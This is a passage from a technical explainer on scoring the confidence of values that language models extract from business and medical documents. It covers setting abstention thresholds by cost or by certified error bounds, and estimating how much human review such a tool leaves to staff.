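A tool can also run conventional OCR and check whether the model's value appears in the OCR text. The comparison has to allow for differences in format, since the tool may store "March 12, 2026" as "2026-03-12".

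An extracted value can appear in a document and still be wrong. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on DocILE, a collection of real business invoices. Of the values the model extracted, 85.4% appeared in the OCR text, but only 51.7% were correct under the study's matching rules. So at least a third of the extracted values were on the page but wrong, for example because they belonged to another field.

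### Signals from the page

The position of a value can reveal this kind of mix-up. Jin and colleagues measure it relative to a nearby label:

z = (center of the value − center of the label) / height of the label

The system finds earlier documents with a similar layout and checks where the same field appeared on them. It divides measurements by the label's height so that pages scanned at different sizes can be compared. The date in the footer of the broadcast confirmation was far from the usual place for an issue date, so its combined score was only 0.083. Another model's correct date scored 0.943. Position is much less informative when the layout is new to the system.

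Low sharpness around the value is another warning, but it fails in the same cases as the sharpness checks on arrival, namely black-and-white faxes and digits that are sharp but wrong. The tool also needs the location on the page where the model found the value, which many models do not output reliably.

Rules provide another signal. When the relevant amounts on an invoice add up, Gosmar and Zenezini's tool raises its confidence in them to near certainty. That is a reasonable way to guard against misread digits, but it is riskier when the tool reads the wrong part of the file. If someone attaches an old quotation to an invoice and the tool takes all three amounts from the quotation, they will still add up, and the tool will give the wrong amounts near-certain confidence.

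Check digits are a stronger test for the fields that have them, though fire ratings do not. An international bank account number includes two digits calculated from the rest, and a random wrong number passes the check only about once in 97 times. Rules still added little in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Most wrong values had a valid format, and the documents contained no identifiers with check digits.

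### The ExtractConf experiment

Since each signal misses some errors, Kumar combined several of them in a system called ExtractConf. Its central idea is to read each document in two ways. One call to the model asks for the value of each required field and tends to return something for every field, even those that are absent or unclear. The other call asks the model to list the values it finds in the document. It tends to miss inconspicuous values but is less likely to fill a gap. If the first call returned an air-leakage rate for the fire door and the second listed none, that would be a reason to doubt the rate.

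Kumar used GPT-4o for both calls and Amazon Textract for OCR. From the results he calculated 40 numbers, or features, for each field:

- Fourteen summarize the token probabilities of the two calls, including the lowest probability as well as the average.
- Twelve compare the extracted values and labels with the OCR text.
- Two measure whether the two calls returned the same value.
- Seven describe the places on the page that the calls used, including their sharpness and the distance between them.
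- Five give the type of field, such as a date or a number.

Kumar trained a program called CatBoost to combine the features, using fields with known correct values. CatBoost builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. For example, a tree might lower the score when a number does not match the OCR text, but penalize a mismatched address less.

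Kumar used 1,339 fields extracted from DocILE invoices, 1,072 for training and 267 for testing. GPT-4o got 26.6% of the test fields wrong, or about 71.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Trained on page-location features | 0.814 | 0.258 |
| Trained on agreement between the two calls | 0.828 | 0.207 |
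| Trained on token-probability features | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Trained on OCR features | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Trained on everything except the second call | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| Trained on all features | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| All features, with isotonic recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

None of the three untrained scores worked well. With a threshold of 0.5, every field would have passed on either average token probability or stated confidence. The full system ranked errors best, but before recalibration its calibration error was higher than the five-sample score's. Isotonic regression cut the system's calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.002. Using a method based on logistic regression instead reduced the calibration error to 0.048 and left the AUROC at 0.928.

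Token probabilities are more useful than the first row suggests. A model trained on 14 summaries of them reached 0.880, compared with 0.705 for their plain average. Part of the gain may come from the field type, which every trained model received and the untrained scores did not. Some fields are harder than others, so field type alone can help a model rank errors.

Kumar concludes from the OCR result that the document's condition predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty does. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that combining signals helps. With about 71 wrong values, each trained model's AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 in either direction, using a standard approximation. The difference between 0.896 and 0.880 behind Kumar's conclusion could easily be chance, but the increase from 0.744 to 0.928 with combined signals is much too large to be chance.

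The two most influential features also measure how closely the OCR text matches the model's value, so they reflect agreement between the OCR and the model as much as the legibility of the page.

The benefit of the second call is also uncertain. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928, again a small difference for this test. It had a larger effect on the error rate among accepted values, averaged over all levels of coverage, which fell from 0.065 to 0.043.

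Kumar also applied the trained system, without retraining it, to 828 fields from CORD, a collection of receipts, which were a new type of document for the system. Its scores still ranked the extracted values fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.858, but they were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.237. Recalibrating the scores with logistic regression on receipts that someone had checked reduced that error to 0.025.

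The experiment also covers only one model, GPT-4o from 2024, and only documents in English. Kumar works at Perfios, a software company, and tested his own system. He does not say whether the training and test fields came from different invoices. If they came from the same invoices, the test may have been easier than real use, because fields from one invoice share a scan and layout.

### A larger test with newer models

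Jin and colleagues provide a partial check on these results. They ran two newer models on about 5,000 DocILE fields each, as well as on synthetic invoices from the FATURA collection and advertising order forms from the VRDU collection. Their system also uses decision trees to combine legibility, OCR matches, position and rules. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Score | DocILE, Qwen / Gemini | FATURA, Qwen / Gemini | VRDU, Qwen / Gemini |
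|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.728 / 0.660 | 0.605 / 0.544 | 0.629 / 0.560 |
| Stated confidence | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.597 / 0.550 |
| Combined signals | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.921 / 0.934 |

The DocILE results are close to Kumar's, even though the models and most of the features differ, so his main finding probably did not depend on GPT-4o or on a lucky set of 267 fields. The near-perfect results on FATURA are probably due largely to its clean, computer-generated pages.

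Merging the two models' outputs, keeping the higher-scoring value where they differed, had little effect on the AUROC. The merged outputs reached 0.915 on DocILE and 0.928 on VRDU, compared with 0.934 for Gemini alone on VRDU.

For DocILE, the system could compare each page with the layouts of 5,180 other documents from the same collection, which an office may not be able to do. The number of similar layouts was the system's most influential signal, so scores would be less reliable for an office that often receives documents from new senders. Both models were small or inexpensive, and the leading models may state their confidence more accurately.

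### Fitting a score to an office's own documents

An office that already reviews documents has most of what it needs to train a combined score. The tool has to save the signals for each value as it reads, and reviewers have to record whether the value was correct. All fields from one document should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the score isn't tested on scans used to train it.

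The office should also measure the AUROC separately for each important field. Suppose a tool gets 99 of 100 names right but only 50 of 100 addresses, and gives every name a score of 0.99 and every address 0.50. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC over all 200 fields is 0.82. But they are no better than chance at telling right addresses from wrong ones, because every address has the same score.

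Mistakes in the reference answers can also distort the result. Goh and Mueller found major errors in the reference answers of every public dataset of this kind that they studied. Suppose 50 of 1,000 extracted values are wrong, and reviewers mark all 50 as wrong but also mark 19 correct values as wrong. If those 19 mistakes fell at random among the correct values, even a score that ranked every value perfectly would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.86 ((50 × 1 + 19 × 0.5) / 69). A second reviewer can find many of these mistakes by rechecking values that have high scores but were marked wrong. Correcting only those would make the score look better than it is, so the reviewer should also recheck a random sample of the other values.

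## Setting the threshold below which the tool abstains

Even with a calibrated score, an office has to decide what probability of being correct a value needs before the tool accepts it.

### The cost rule

Designers of early machines that read printed characters had to make the same decision, because worn print and equipment noise left some characters unclear. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated this decision as a problem of minimizing expected cost. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule and how its error and rejection rates depend on each other.

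The rule takes one line to derive. Let p be the chance that a value is correct, E the cost of accepting a wrong value and R the cost of a review. Accepting the value costs (1 − p) × E on average, and reviewing it costs R. The tool should therefore accept when

(1 − p) × E < R, or p > 1 − R/E

The costs of a review and an error can be in dollars, minutes or any other unit, as long as both use the same one. If a review costs 2 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. Accepting a value with a 99% chance of being correct has an expected cost of 1, which is less than the cost of a review. At 95%, the expected cost is 5, so a review costs less.

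This version assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they get 1% of values wrong, the expected cost of a review rises to 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, and the threshold drops to 0.97.

The tool's estimate of p does not have to be exact, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the chance of being correct is 0.88 or 0.96. An office with a threshold of 0.98 can likewise ignore poor calibration among values scored around 0.60, since its staff will review them all anyway.

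Poor calibration near the threshold is expensive, though. Suppose values scored 0.98 are right only 93% of the time. Accepting one has an expected error cost of 0.07 × 100 = 7, while reviewing it costs 2, so accepting 1,000 of them would cost 5,000 more than reviewing them. The office should use its checked values to find the score at which 98% are correct, which might be 0.995. If no score is that reliable, the tool should abstain on every value of that kind.

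### Using a target error rate instead

Many offices cannot put a price on an error, so they limit the error rate among the items the tool accepts, for example to 2%. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared this approach with the cost rule and a third approach, which fixes the coverage and minimizes errors. They proved that all three lead to the same procedure, in which the tool ranks items by their chance of being wrong and accepts them up to a cutoff. The three approaches differ only in where they set that cutoff.

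A 2% target applies to the average chance of error across all accepted values, so the tool can accept some values with a higher chance if others are low enough. Suppose 800 values each have a 1% chance of being wrong and 200 each have a 5% chance. The average is 1.8%, so a tool with a 2% target accepts them all. With the costs above, the 18 expected errors would cost 100 each, or 1,800 in total. Reviewing the 200 riskier values would lower the total to 1,200 (800 for errors and 400 for reviews).

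R/E is the highest risk of error worth taking on any single value. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) instead recommends it as the target for the average error rate, which would be 2% here. Using R/E as an average lets the tool accept some values whose risk is above R/E, and those values cost more than they save.

### Fields with different stakes

The threshold depends on the cost of an error, so fields in the same document need different thresholds. These are invented error costs for three fields of the fire-door submittal, where reviewing any one field costs 2.

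| Field | Cost of an error | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's name | 10 | 0.80 |
| Door width | 100 | 0.98 |
| Fire rating | 2,000 | 0.999 |

The last threshold is hard to use. To show with 90% confidence that at least 99.9% of the ratings above some score are correct, the office would need about 2,300 checked ratings above that score with no errors. Few offices have that many, so it makes more sense for a person to check every fire rating.

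Different fields may need different thresholds even when the costs are the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In document review, dates with a score of 0.98 might be correct 99% of the time, while addresses with the same score might be correct 93% of the time. A single threshold would then be too strict for dates or too lenient for addresses.

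### Drug labels and radiology reports

A medical study shows how much a single threshold can hide. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract items such as drug names, conditions and side effects from 1,000 FDA drug labels, the official documents that describe a drug's uses and risks. Each item's score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A second model, GPT-5-mini, graded the items against the label text from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as correct. Of the 110,664 items with both a score and a grade, 97.7% were correct.

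GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the labels, with more items correct than its confidence scores implied. It was overconfident only on the pediatric use section, where just 74.3% of the items were correct.

Shrestha and Kim then set a target of at most 5% errors among accepted items. They chose thresholds on a random half of the items and tested them on the other half. A single threshold for all sections accepted everything, because only 2.3% of the items were wrong to begin with. Separate thresholds for each section gave very different results.

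| Section | Items | Abstained on | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% | 97.9% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Pediatric use | 1,954 | 100% | None accepted |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Geriatric use | 468 | 0% | 100% |

The two largest sections contain 89% of the items, so the overall error rate depends mostly on them. Pediatric use contains less than 2% of the items but about 500 of the 2,557 errors. With the single threshold, the tool would have met its 5% target while about a quarter of the pediatric items were wrong. An office that reports one accuracy figure for all its fields can have the same problem, especially if its most important field is rare.

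The tool has to abstain more often when its score doesn't separate wrong items well from correct ones, as happened with drug interactions and contraindications. The published figures imply that about 5% of the items in these two sections combined were wrong, so the sections were already close to the target. The tool still had to abstain on more than half of the items, because many wrong ones scored almost as high as correct ones. Both sections needed a threshold above 0.999.

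The same model, GPT-4.1, was overconfident on radiology reports. Shrestha and Kim tested it and Llama 4 Maverick on 100 chest X-ray reports in which physicians had marked the correct items. No threshold met a 5% target for either model. With a 10% target, GPT-4.1 abstained on 59.3% of items and Llama on 19.6%. They attribute the difference to Llama's better confidence scores, but Llama also made fewer errors to begin with (13.5% of its items, compared with 20.2% for GPT-4.1). Both models abstained on every finding in the category for uncertain observations.

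Shrestha and Kim suggest that the format of the documents explains the reversal. Drug labels use standard wording, while radiologists write in terse shorthand and hedge. A model may record a finding as definitely present when the radiologist wrote that it "cannot be excluded". Whatever the reason, an office can't assume that a threshold that works on one kind of document will suit another.

The study used text, so it did not test the models on poor scans. A language model graded the drug-label items, and any mistakes it made would affect the error rates for every section.

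The radiology thresholds also missed their target error rate of 10%. In the half of the data kept for testing, 12.4% of the items accepted from GPT-4.1 were wrong, as were 13.0% of those from Llama. One likely cause is that Shrestha and Kim chose the lowest threshold that met the target in the first half. They left no margin for chance differences between the halves, even though they describe the result as guaranteed.

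### Adding a margin for chance

Conformal prediction and risk control are related families of methods that allow for luck in the sample. The office collects a calibration sample, a set of checked values not used to train the tool or its score. For each possible threshold, the office counts the errors among the values the tool would accept and calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with that count. A threshold passes only if its upper bound is at or below the target error rate.

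The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In the form that Kotte uses, it is

upper bound = r + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of accepted values in the sample, r is the share of them that are wrong, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. Suppose the tool accepts 600 fields and 6 are wrong, so r is 1%. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1:

upper bound = 0.01 + √(ln 20 / 1,200) = 0.01 + 0.05 = 6%

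The office observed an error rate of 1% but can certify only about 6%. A slightly less cautious version with ln(1/δ) gives 5.4%.

The bound is so high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary as much as possible, while a sample with 1% errors varies little. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance in the sample and gives 3.2%. When every value is either right or wrong, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a still tighter bound of about 1.75%. To certify an error rate of at most 2% when 1% of the accepted values are wrong, the office has to check about 15,000 accepted values with Hoeffding's bound and about 400 with the exact one.

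Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Kotte avoids this by starting with the highest threshold, working down and stopping at the first failure. The tool then uses the lowest threshold that passed. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 checked fields, a 2% target and exact bounds at 90% confidence.

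| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 3 | 0.60% | 1.33% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 600 | 6 | 1.00% | 1.75% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 700 | 9 | 1.29% | 2.02% | Fail, stop |
| 0.90 | 800 | 16 | 2.00% | 2.80% | Not tested |

The tool should use a threshold of 0.98. An office that looked only at the observed error rate would choose 0.90 and accept 200 more fields, but it would have no margin if the sample happened to contain fewer errors than usual.

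It is also possible to fix the coverage first and then calculate how many accepted answers are likely to be correct. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, do this for question answering. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, their bound is

share correct among accepted ≥ share of correct answers kept × base accuracy / coverage

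If a model is right 85% of the time, and the threshold keeps 90% of its correct answers at a coverage of 80%, then 0.90 × 0.85 / 0.80, or about 96%, of the answers it gives are correct. The formula treats the accuracy in the sample as exact, so it too leaves out some of the effect of chance. The guaranteed accuracy can also be rather low. In the experiments, the average share of correct answers was 75%.

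### What the guarantee depends on

All of these methods assume that new documents resemble the calibration sample. The usual form of this assumption, called exchangeability, is that every ordering of the old and new documents is equally likely. A sample of clean PDFs from last spring does not meet this condition if half of this month's documents are faxes.

The simple bounds also assume that the checked values are independent, but fields from one document come from the same scan. If the 600 accepted fields come from 60 submittals, one bad fax could account for all 6 errors, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests. The office can avoid this by drawing one field at random from each document, or by treating each document's error rate as a single result. Shrestha and Kim split individual items at random, so items from the same drug label could end up in both halves of their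 data.

The guarantee applies to the average across all the fields the threshold covers. A certified error rate of 2% can still include a much higher rate for one field, such as pediatric use. An office that wants a guarantee for fire ratings needs a calibration sample of fire ratings.

### Results from 716 configurations

Guaranteed thresholds are often unavailable. Kotte tested six open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, taking multiple-choice exams and extracting fields into a fixed format. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target error rate between 5% and 20%.

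Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold for 51 configurations (7%), the Bernstein bound for 72, and a third method, based on betting, for 80. The betting method starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each checked value in turn that the true error rate is below the target. With a 5% target and the largest bet Kotte allows, a correct value multiplies the stake by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If the true error rate is at or above the target, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. A stake of 10 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below the target, and reaching it takes about 95 values if all are correct.

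The guarantees held when Kotte tested them on data like the calibration sample. No certified threshold missed its target in the main test. Over five random splits of the data, 1 of the 409 thresholds certified by betting missed its target. Thresholds tuned on the same data without a guarantee missed a 10% target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

Few configurations passed, mainly because the models made too many errors. On seven of the datasets, between 33% and 80% of the output was wrong on average, and when the base error rate is above the target, the tool has to abstain on some output however good the score is. The field-extraction dataset had a base error rate of 3% and accounted for most of the successes. Its documents follow templates, so real paperwork would probably be harder.

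The search procedure probably also reduced the number of certificates. With a 10% target, Hoeffding's bound cannot certify fewer than 150 accepted items, even if all of them are correct. Kotte's search starts at the highest threshold that accepts at least 20 items and stops at the first failure, so it may stop before it reaches a set large enough to pass. An office can start at a lower threshold that accepts several hundred items, provided it chooses that threshold without looking at which items are wrong.

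Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in 16 combinations of model and datasets. Some combinations moved from finding names in news reports to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia articles, and others moved from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. Fourteen of the 16 thresholds missed the target error rate of 10%, with between 19% and 100% of the accepted output wrong. The other two met the target only because the tool abstained on nearly everything.

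This was a severe test, because the models' base error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. Kotte also reports that the Qwen models, which made up 11 of the 16 combinations, could not be certified at 10% on the original datasets, so some of the thresholds may have been unreliable before they were applied to the new ones. Even so, the experiment shows that a threshold can fail badly on new documents without the failure showing in the confidence scores. Correcting the threshold requires checked values from those documents.

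### Prediction sets on receipts

Conformal prediction can also give a list of possible answers instead of just one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) applied it to WildReceipt, a collection of 1,739 phone photographs of receipts. Their model, LayoutLMv2, assigns each word one of 23 labels, such as date, subtotal, total or tip.

The model gives every word a raw score for each label. Rombach and Mehdiyev took 100 receipts with known labels and found the cutoff that 98% of the correct labels reached. For each word on a new receipt, the tool lists every label that reaches this cutoff. The tool can accept "total" if it is the only label listed, but a person has to choose if "subtotal" is listed too.

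On 472 new receipts, the method gave 70% of the words a single label and another 24% two labels. The single labels were correct 98.3% of the time, but the method guarantees only that the list of labels contains the correct one for 98% of all words, not for single-label words alone. An office that accepts single labels automatically therefore needs a separate bound on their error rate.

Individual fields again differed from the average. The list contained the correct label 99.5% of the time for product prices but 93.1% of the time for tip amounts, even though tip amounts had the longest lists. Tips are rare on receipts, so the model had few examples to learn from.

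Small error rates per word also add up over a document. The lists missed the correct label for about 2% of words, but 41% of the receipts contained at least one miss. An office that needs whole receipts to be right should therefore set its target per receipt rather than per word.

The lists contain possible labels for a word, not possible readings of it. On the fire-door certificate, the method could report that "90" might be the door's rating or the frame's, but it couldn't report that the smudged number might be 45. To do that, the tool would need a model that scores each possible rating against the image.

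Rombach and Mehdiyev also used the 100 calibration receipts to choose the best version of their model during training, which weakens the guarantee. The results on new receipts still met the target.

Stricter targets quickly made the lists useless. Raising the guarantee from 98% to 99% cut the share of words with a single label from 70% to 8%. At 99.5%, no word had a single label, and the average list contained 12 of the 23 labels, so a person would have had to check every word on every receipt.

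## How much abstention a tool can afford before it stops being useful

A tool that sends every value to a person makes no errors of its own but saves no work. To decide how often the tool should abstain, an office needs to know how the error rate changes as the tool accepts more values, and how many hours people will spend reviewing the rest.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the accepted error rate against coverage. To draw one, the office sorts its checked values from highest score to lowest, then moves down the list, recording the share of all values covered so far and the share of those that are wrong. The table below extends the threshold search's invented 1,000-field example to full coverage.

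| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong fields accepted | Accepted error rate | Error rate among the fields just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 9 | 1.3% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 7% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 24% |
| None | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 60% |

Each row is an operating point, a combination of coverage and error rate that the office can choose by setting the threshold. Ignoring the margin for chance, an office with a 2% error limit would choose a threshold of 0.90 and get 80% coverage. The last row gives the base error rate, 10%.

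The last column shows the errors added by each further increase in coverage. Moving from 80% to 90% coverage would save 100 reviews but let through 24 more errors. The accepted error rate makes this step look less risky than it is, because it averages the 100 new fields with the 800 safer ones already accepted.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that this measure favors models that were accurate to begin with. The average also includes levels of coverage that an office would never use, so the curve itself is more informative.

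### The least a tool has to withhold

If a tool makes too many errors, even a perfect score cannot avoid a certain amount of abstention. Let m be the base error rate, a the target error rate and p the coverage. The accepted fields can contain errors amounting to at most a × p of all fields. The withheld fields can account for at most 1 − p, which happens when every one of them is wrong. Together they have to account for all the errors:

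m ≤ a × p + (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a ceiling on coverage and a floor on abstention:

coverage ≤ (1 − m) / (1 − a)

abstention rate ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

Kotte proves this and shows that a perfect ranking reaches the floor when every item is either right or wrong. With a base error rate of 10% and a target of 2%, the floor is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 fields with 100 errors, the tool has to withhold at least 82, which leaves 18 errors among 918 accepted fields. Withholding 80 would not be enough, because removing wrong fields also reduces the number accepted.

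The minimum abstention rate needed to meet an error target depends mostly on the base error rate. At a base error rate of 10%, tightening the target from 5% to 1% raises the minimum from 5.3% to 9.1%. At a base error rate of 25%, the minimum is 21% even with the 5% target. An office whose staff can review only a tenth of the fields would then need a better reading model or better scans, because no confidence score could reduce abstention that far. In Kotte's tests on finding names in news reports, the base error rate fell from 42% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 24% for one with 72 billion. That lowered the minimum abstention rate for a 10% target from 35.6% to 15.6%.

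### Why real scores need more

With the score in the table, the tool withholds 200 fields, not 82, to reach the 2% target. Of those 200, 84 are wrong and 116 are right.

Some of this excess is unavoidable. If the strokes on the fire-door certificate fit 45 and 90 minutes equally well, no score can show which reading is right. Other correct values get low scores because the scoring method ranks values badly. Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration does little to fix this, because it rarely changes the ranking.

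Withholding whole documents can also push abstention far above the floor. Suppose every document has 20 fields and exactly two are wrong. The base error rate is 10%, and it stays at 10% among the remaining documents however many the tool withholds. The tool cannot reach the floor of 8.2% because no document is entirely wrong.

Kotte's results show that the excess can grow quickly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 34% of trivia questions wrong. These are its abstention rates at three targets, using the best available score.

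| Target error rate | Floor | Observed abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 27% |
| 15% | 22.4% | 35% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 99% |

Kotte's thresholds include a margin for chance, which explains part of the difference. Even so, an office that tightened its target from 15% to 10% would have turned a useful tool into one that answered almost nothing.

Jin and colleagues report both base accuracy and coverage, so the same comparison is possible for documents. The table covers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with their combined score. The ceilings are derived here from their accuracy figures; Jin and colleagues do not calculate them.

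| Collection | Base accuracy | Ceiling at 5% error | Coverage at 5% error | Ceiling at 10% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE, real invoices | 53.8% | 56.6% | 21.4% | 59.8% | 42.6% |
| FATURA, synthetic invoices | 63.9% | 67.3% | 66.6% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| VRDU, advertising orders | 63.7% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 70.8% | 66.9% |

On the synthetic invoices, the score comes within a point of the ceiling, so a better score could hardly help. The tool still withholds about three fields in ten at a 10% target because the model misreads or misplaces too many values. On the real invoices, a better score could raise coverage at a 5% target from 21% to as much as 57%. Gemini's own stated confidence would have been nearly useless, because with it the tool could accept only 7.0% of fields on FATURA and 0.1% on each of the other collections at a 10% target.

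### Checking a published coverage claim

Readers can also use the ceiling to test claims about a tool. Kumar's paper on ExtractConf, the system that combines 40 signals, reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts 80% of fields and 73.3% when it accepts all of them. The calculation that follows is based on those figures and is not a correction by Kumar.

Even if the 80% of fields that the system accepts included every correct one, their accuracy would be only 73.3 / 80, or about 92%, so 99.1% is impossible at that coverage. At 99.1% accuracy, coverage could be at most 73.3 / 99.1, or about 74%.

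The true coverage is probably well below the 74% ceiling. About 71 of the 267 fields in the test were wrong, so reaching the ceiling would require an AUROC of at least 0.97, and Kumar reports 0.928. If the 99.1% was calculated from the test fields, the tool must have accepted 106 to 117 of them with one error, which is a coverage of 40% to 44%.

The paper's abstract is easier to reconcile with the data because it gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band" without giving the number of fields in that band. The mismatch does not affect the AUROC results, but an office that expected to review 20% of its fields might have to review nearly 60%.

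### From fields to documents

As in the earlier ten-field example, a high acceptance rate for fields can still leave most documents in the review queue. With 20 fields to a document, a 95% acceptance rate and independent flags, the share of documents without any flag is

0.95^20 = 36%

A person has to open 64% of the documents. For 90% to go through without a person opening them, the tool would have to accept each field about 99.5% of the time.

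Fewer documents need a person when the flags cluster in the same ones. In 1,000 documents with 20 fields each, a 5% abstention rate produces 1,000 flags. If each affected document has ten flags, only 100 documents need a person and the other 900 need no review. But flags can also be spread more evenly than chance would predict. If the tool can never read the handwritten date, every document gets one flag. Field coverage is still 95%, but every document needs a person. Fixing that one field, or dropping it if nobody needs it, would help more than improving all the others.

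A tool can also approve less of its output automatically when it combines several extracted pieces. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from company documents and uses them to generate new documents. The system automatically approved 71.4% of the rules but only 29.8% of the 812 documents it generated. It sent 52.0% of the documents to people and rejected 18.2%. The compounding of errors across rules does not fully explain the lower approval rate, because the system also failed to carry some rules into the documents and to adapt the text to its intended readers.

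### Counting the reviewers' mistakes

People also make errors, so the accepted error rate is only part of what reaches the final record. If c is the coverage,

total error rate = c × accepted error rate + (1 − c) × reviewers' error rate

At 80% coverage, if the tool gets 2% of the fields it accepts wrong and reviewers get 1% of the rest wrong, the total error rate is 1.6% + 0.2% = 1.8%. The next table applies the formula to the 1,000 fields in the first example.

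| Coverage | Fields reviewed | Total wrong if reviewers err on 1% | Total wrong if reviewers err on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 8 | 28 |
| 60% | 400 | 10 | 26 |
| 70% | 300 | 12 | 24 |
| 80% | 200 | 18 | 26 |
| 90% | 100 | 41 | 45 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Each extra review in the table reduces total errors if reviewers are careful, but if they err on 5% of fields, abstention helps only until coverage drops to 70%. The tool is wrong on 3 of the next 100 fields, and these reviewers would be wrong on about 5, so handing those 100 fields to them adds errors and takes more of their time.

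The reviewers' error rate has to be measured on the fields the tool withholds, because these are often harder than average. Lonkar also counts ambiguity that review doesn't resolve as part of the remaining loss. A reviewer cannot make a smudged rating legible, for example, so any value they enter for it is still a guess.

### A day's queue in hours

Suppose an office receives 600 documents a day with 20 fields each, and the tool withholds 5% of the 12,000 fields, which is 600. A reviewer needs 30 seconds to open a document and find the right page, then 15 seconds for each field. If the flags are independent, they affect 385 documents:

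385 × 30 seconds + 600 × 15 seconds = 20,550 seconds, or 5.7 hours

If the same 600 flags fall on only 60 documents, the work takes 3.0 hours. The abstention rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the workload.

At a 5% abstention rate, the review work takes 5.7 hours a day, so one reviewer with six hours a day for it can just keep up. If a run of poor scans raises the rate to 6%, the daily work grows to about 6.5 hours, half an hour more than the reviewer has. After 20 working days the backlog is about 11 hours, and a new document waits almost two days. When the rate returns to 5%, the reviewer has only about 17 spare minutes a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 38 working days.

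Waits can build up even when the reviewer has enough time for the average load, because documents arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average number of documents waiting or under review is u / (1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. The average is 4 documents at 80% use and 19 at 95%, the load in this example.

A backlog can cause errors as well as delays. An architect's deadline keeps running while a submittal waits, and reviewers who hurry may make more mistakes. If haste raised their error rate from 1% to 5%, the total number of wrong fields at 80% coverage would rise from 18 to 26.

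Lonkar therefore proposes choosing the threshold under a cap on the share of cases that staff can review. If no threshold meets both the error limit and the cap, the tool does not qualify to process documents on its own. The office also must not loosen the threshold after seeing the errors in the final test, because the test would then no longer be independent.

### Automation rates reported from use

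Published automation rates can include documents that people reviewed. Gosmar and Zenezini report an automation rate of 97.0% for their invoice tool on 955 documents. They counted a document as automated if it went through the AI pipeline rather than older OCR software or a manual web portal, even if a person also reviewed it. They give a review rate of 15%. If that rate applies to the automated documents, about 82% of the total went through without anyone checking them.

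The paper compares its 97% automatic processing rate with accuracy figures of 85% to 95% for traditional OCR systems. These measure different things, since a tool can process every document automatically and still get many of them wrong.

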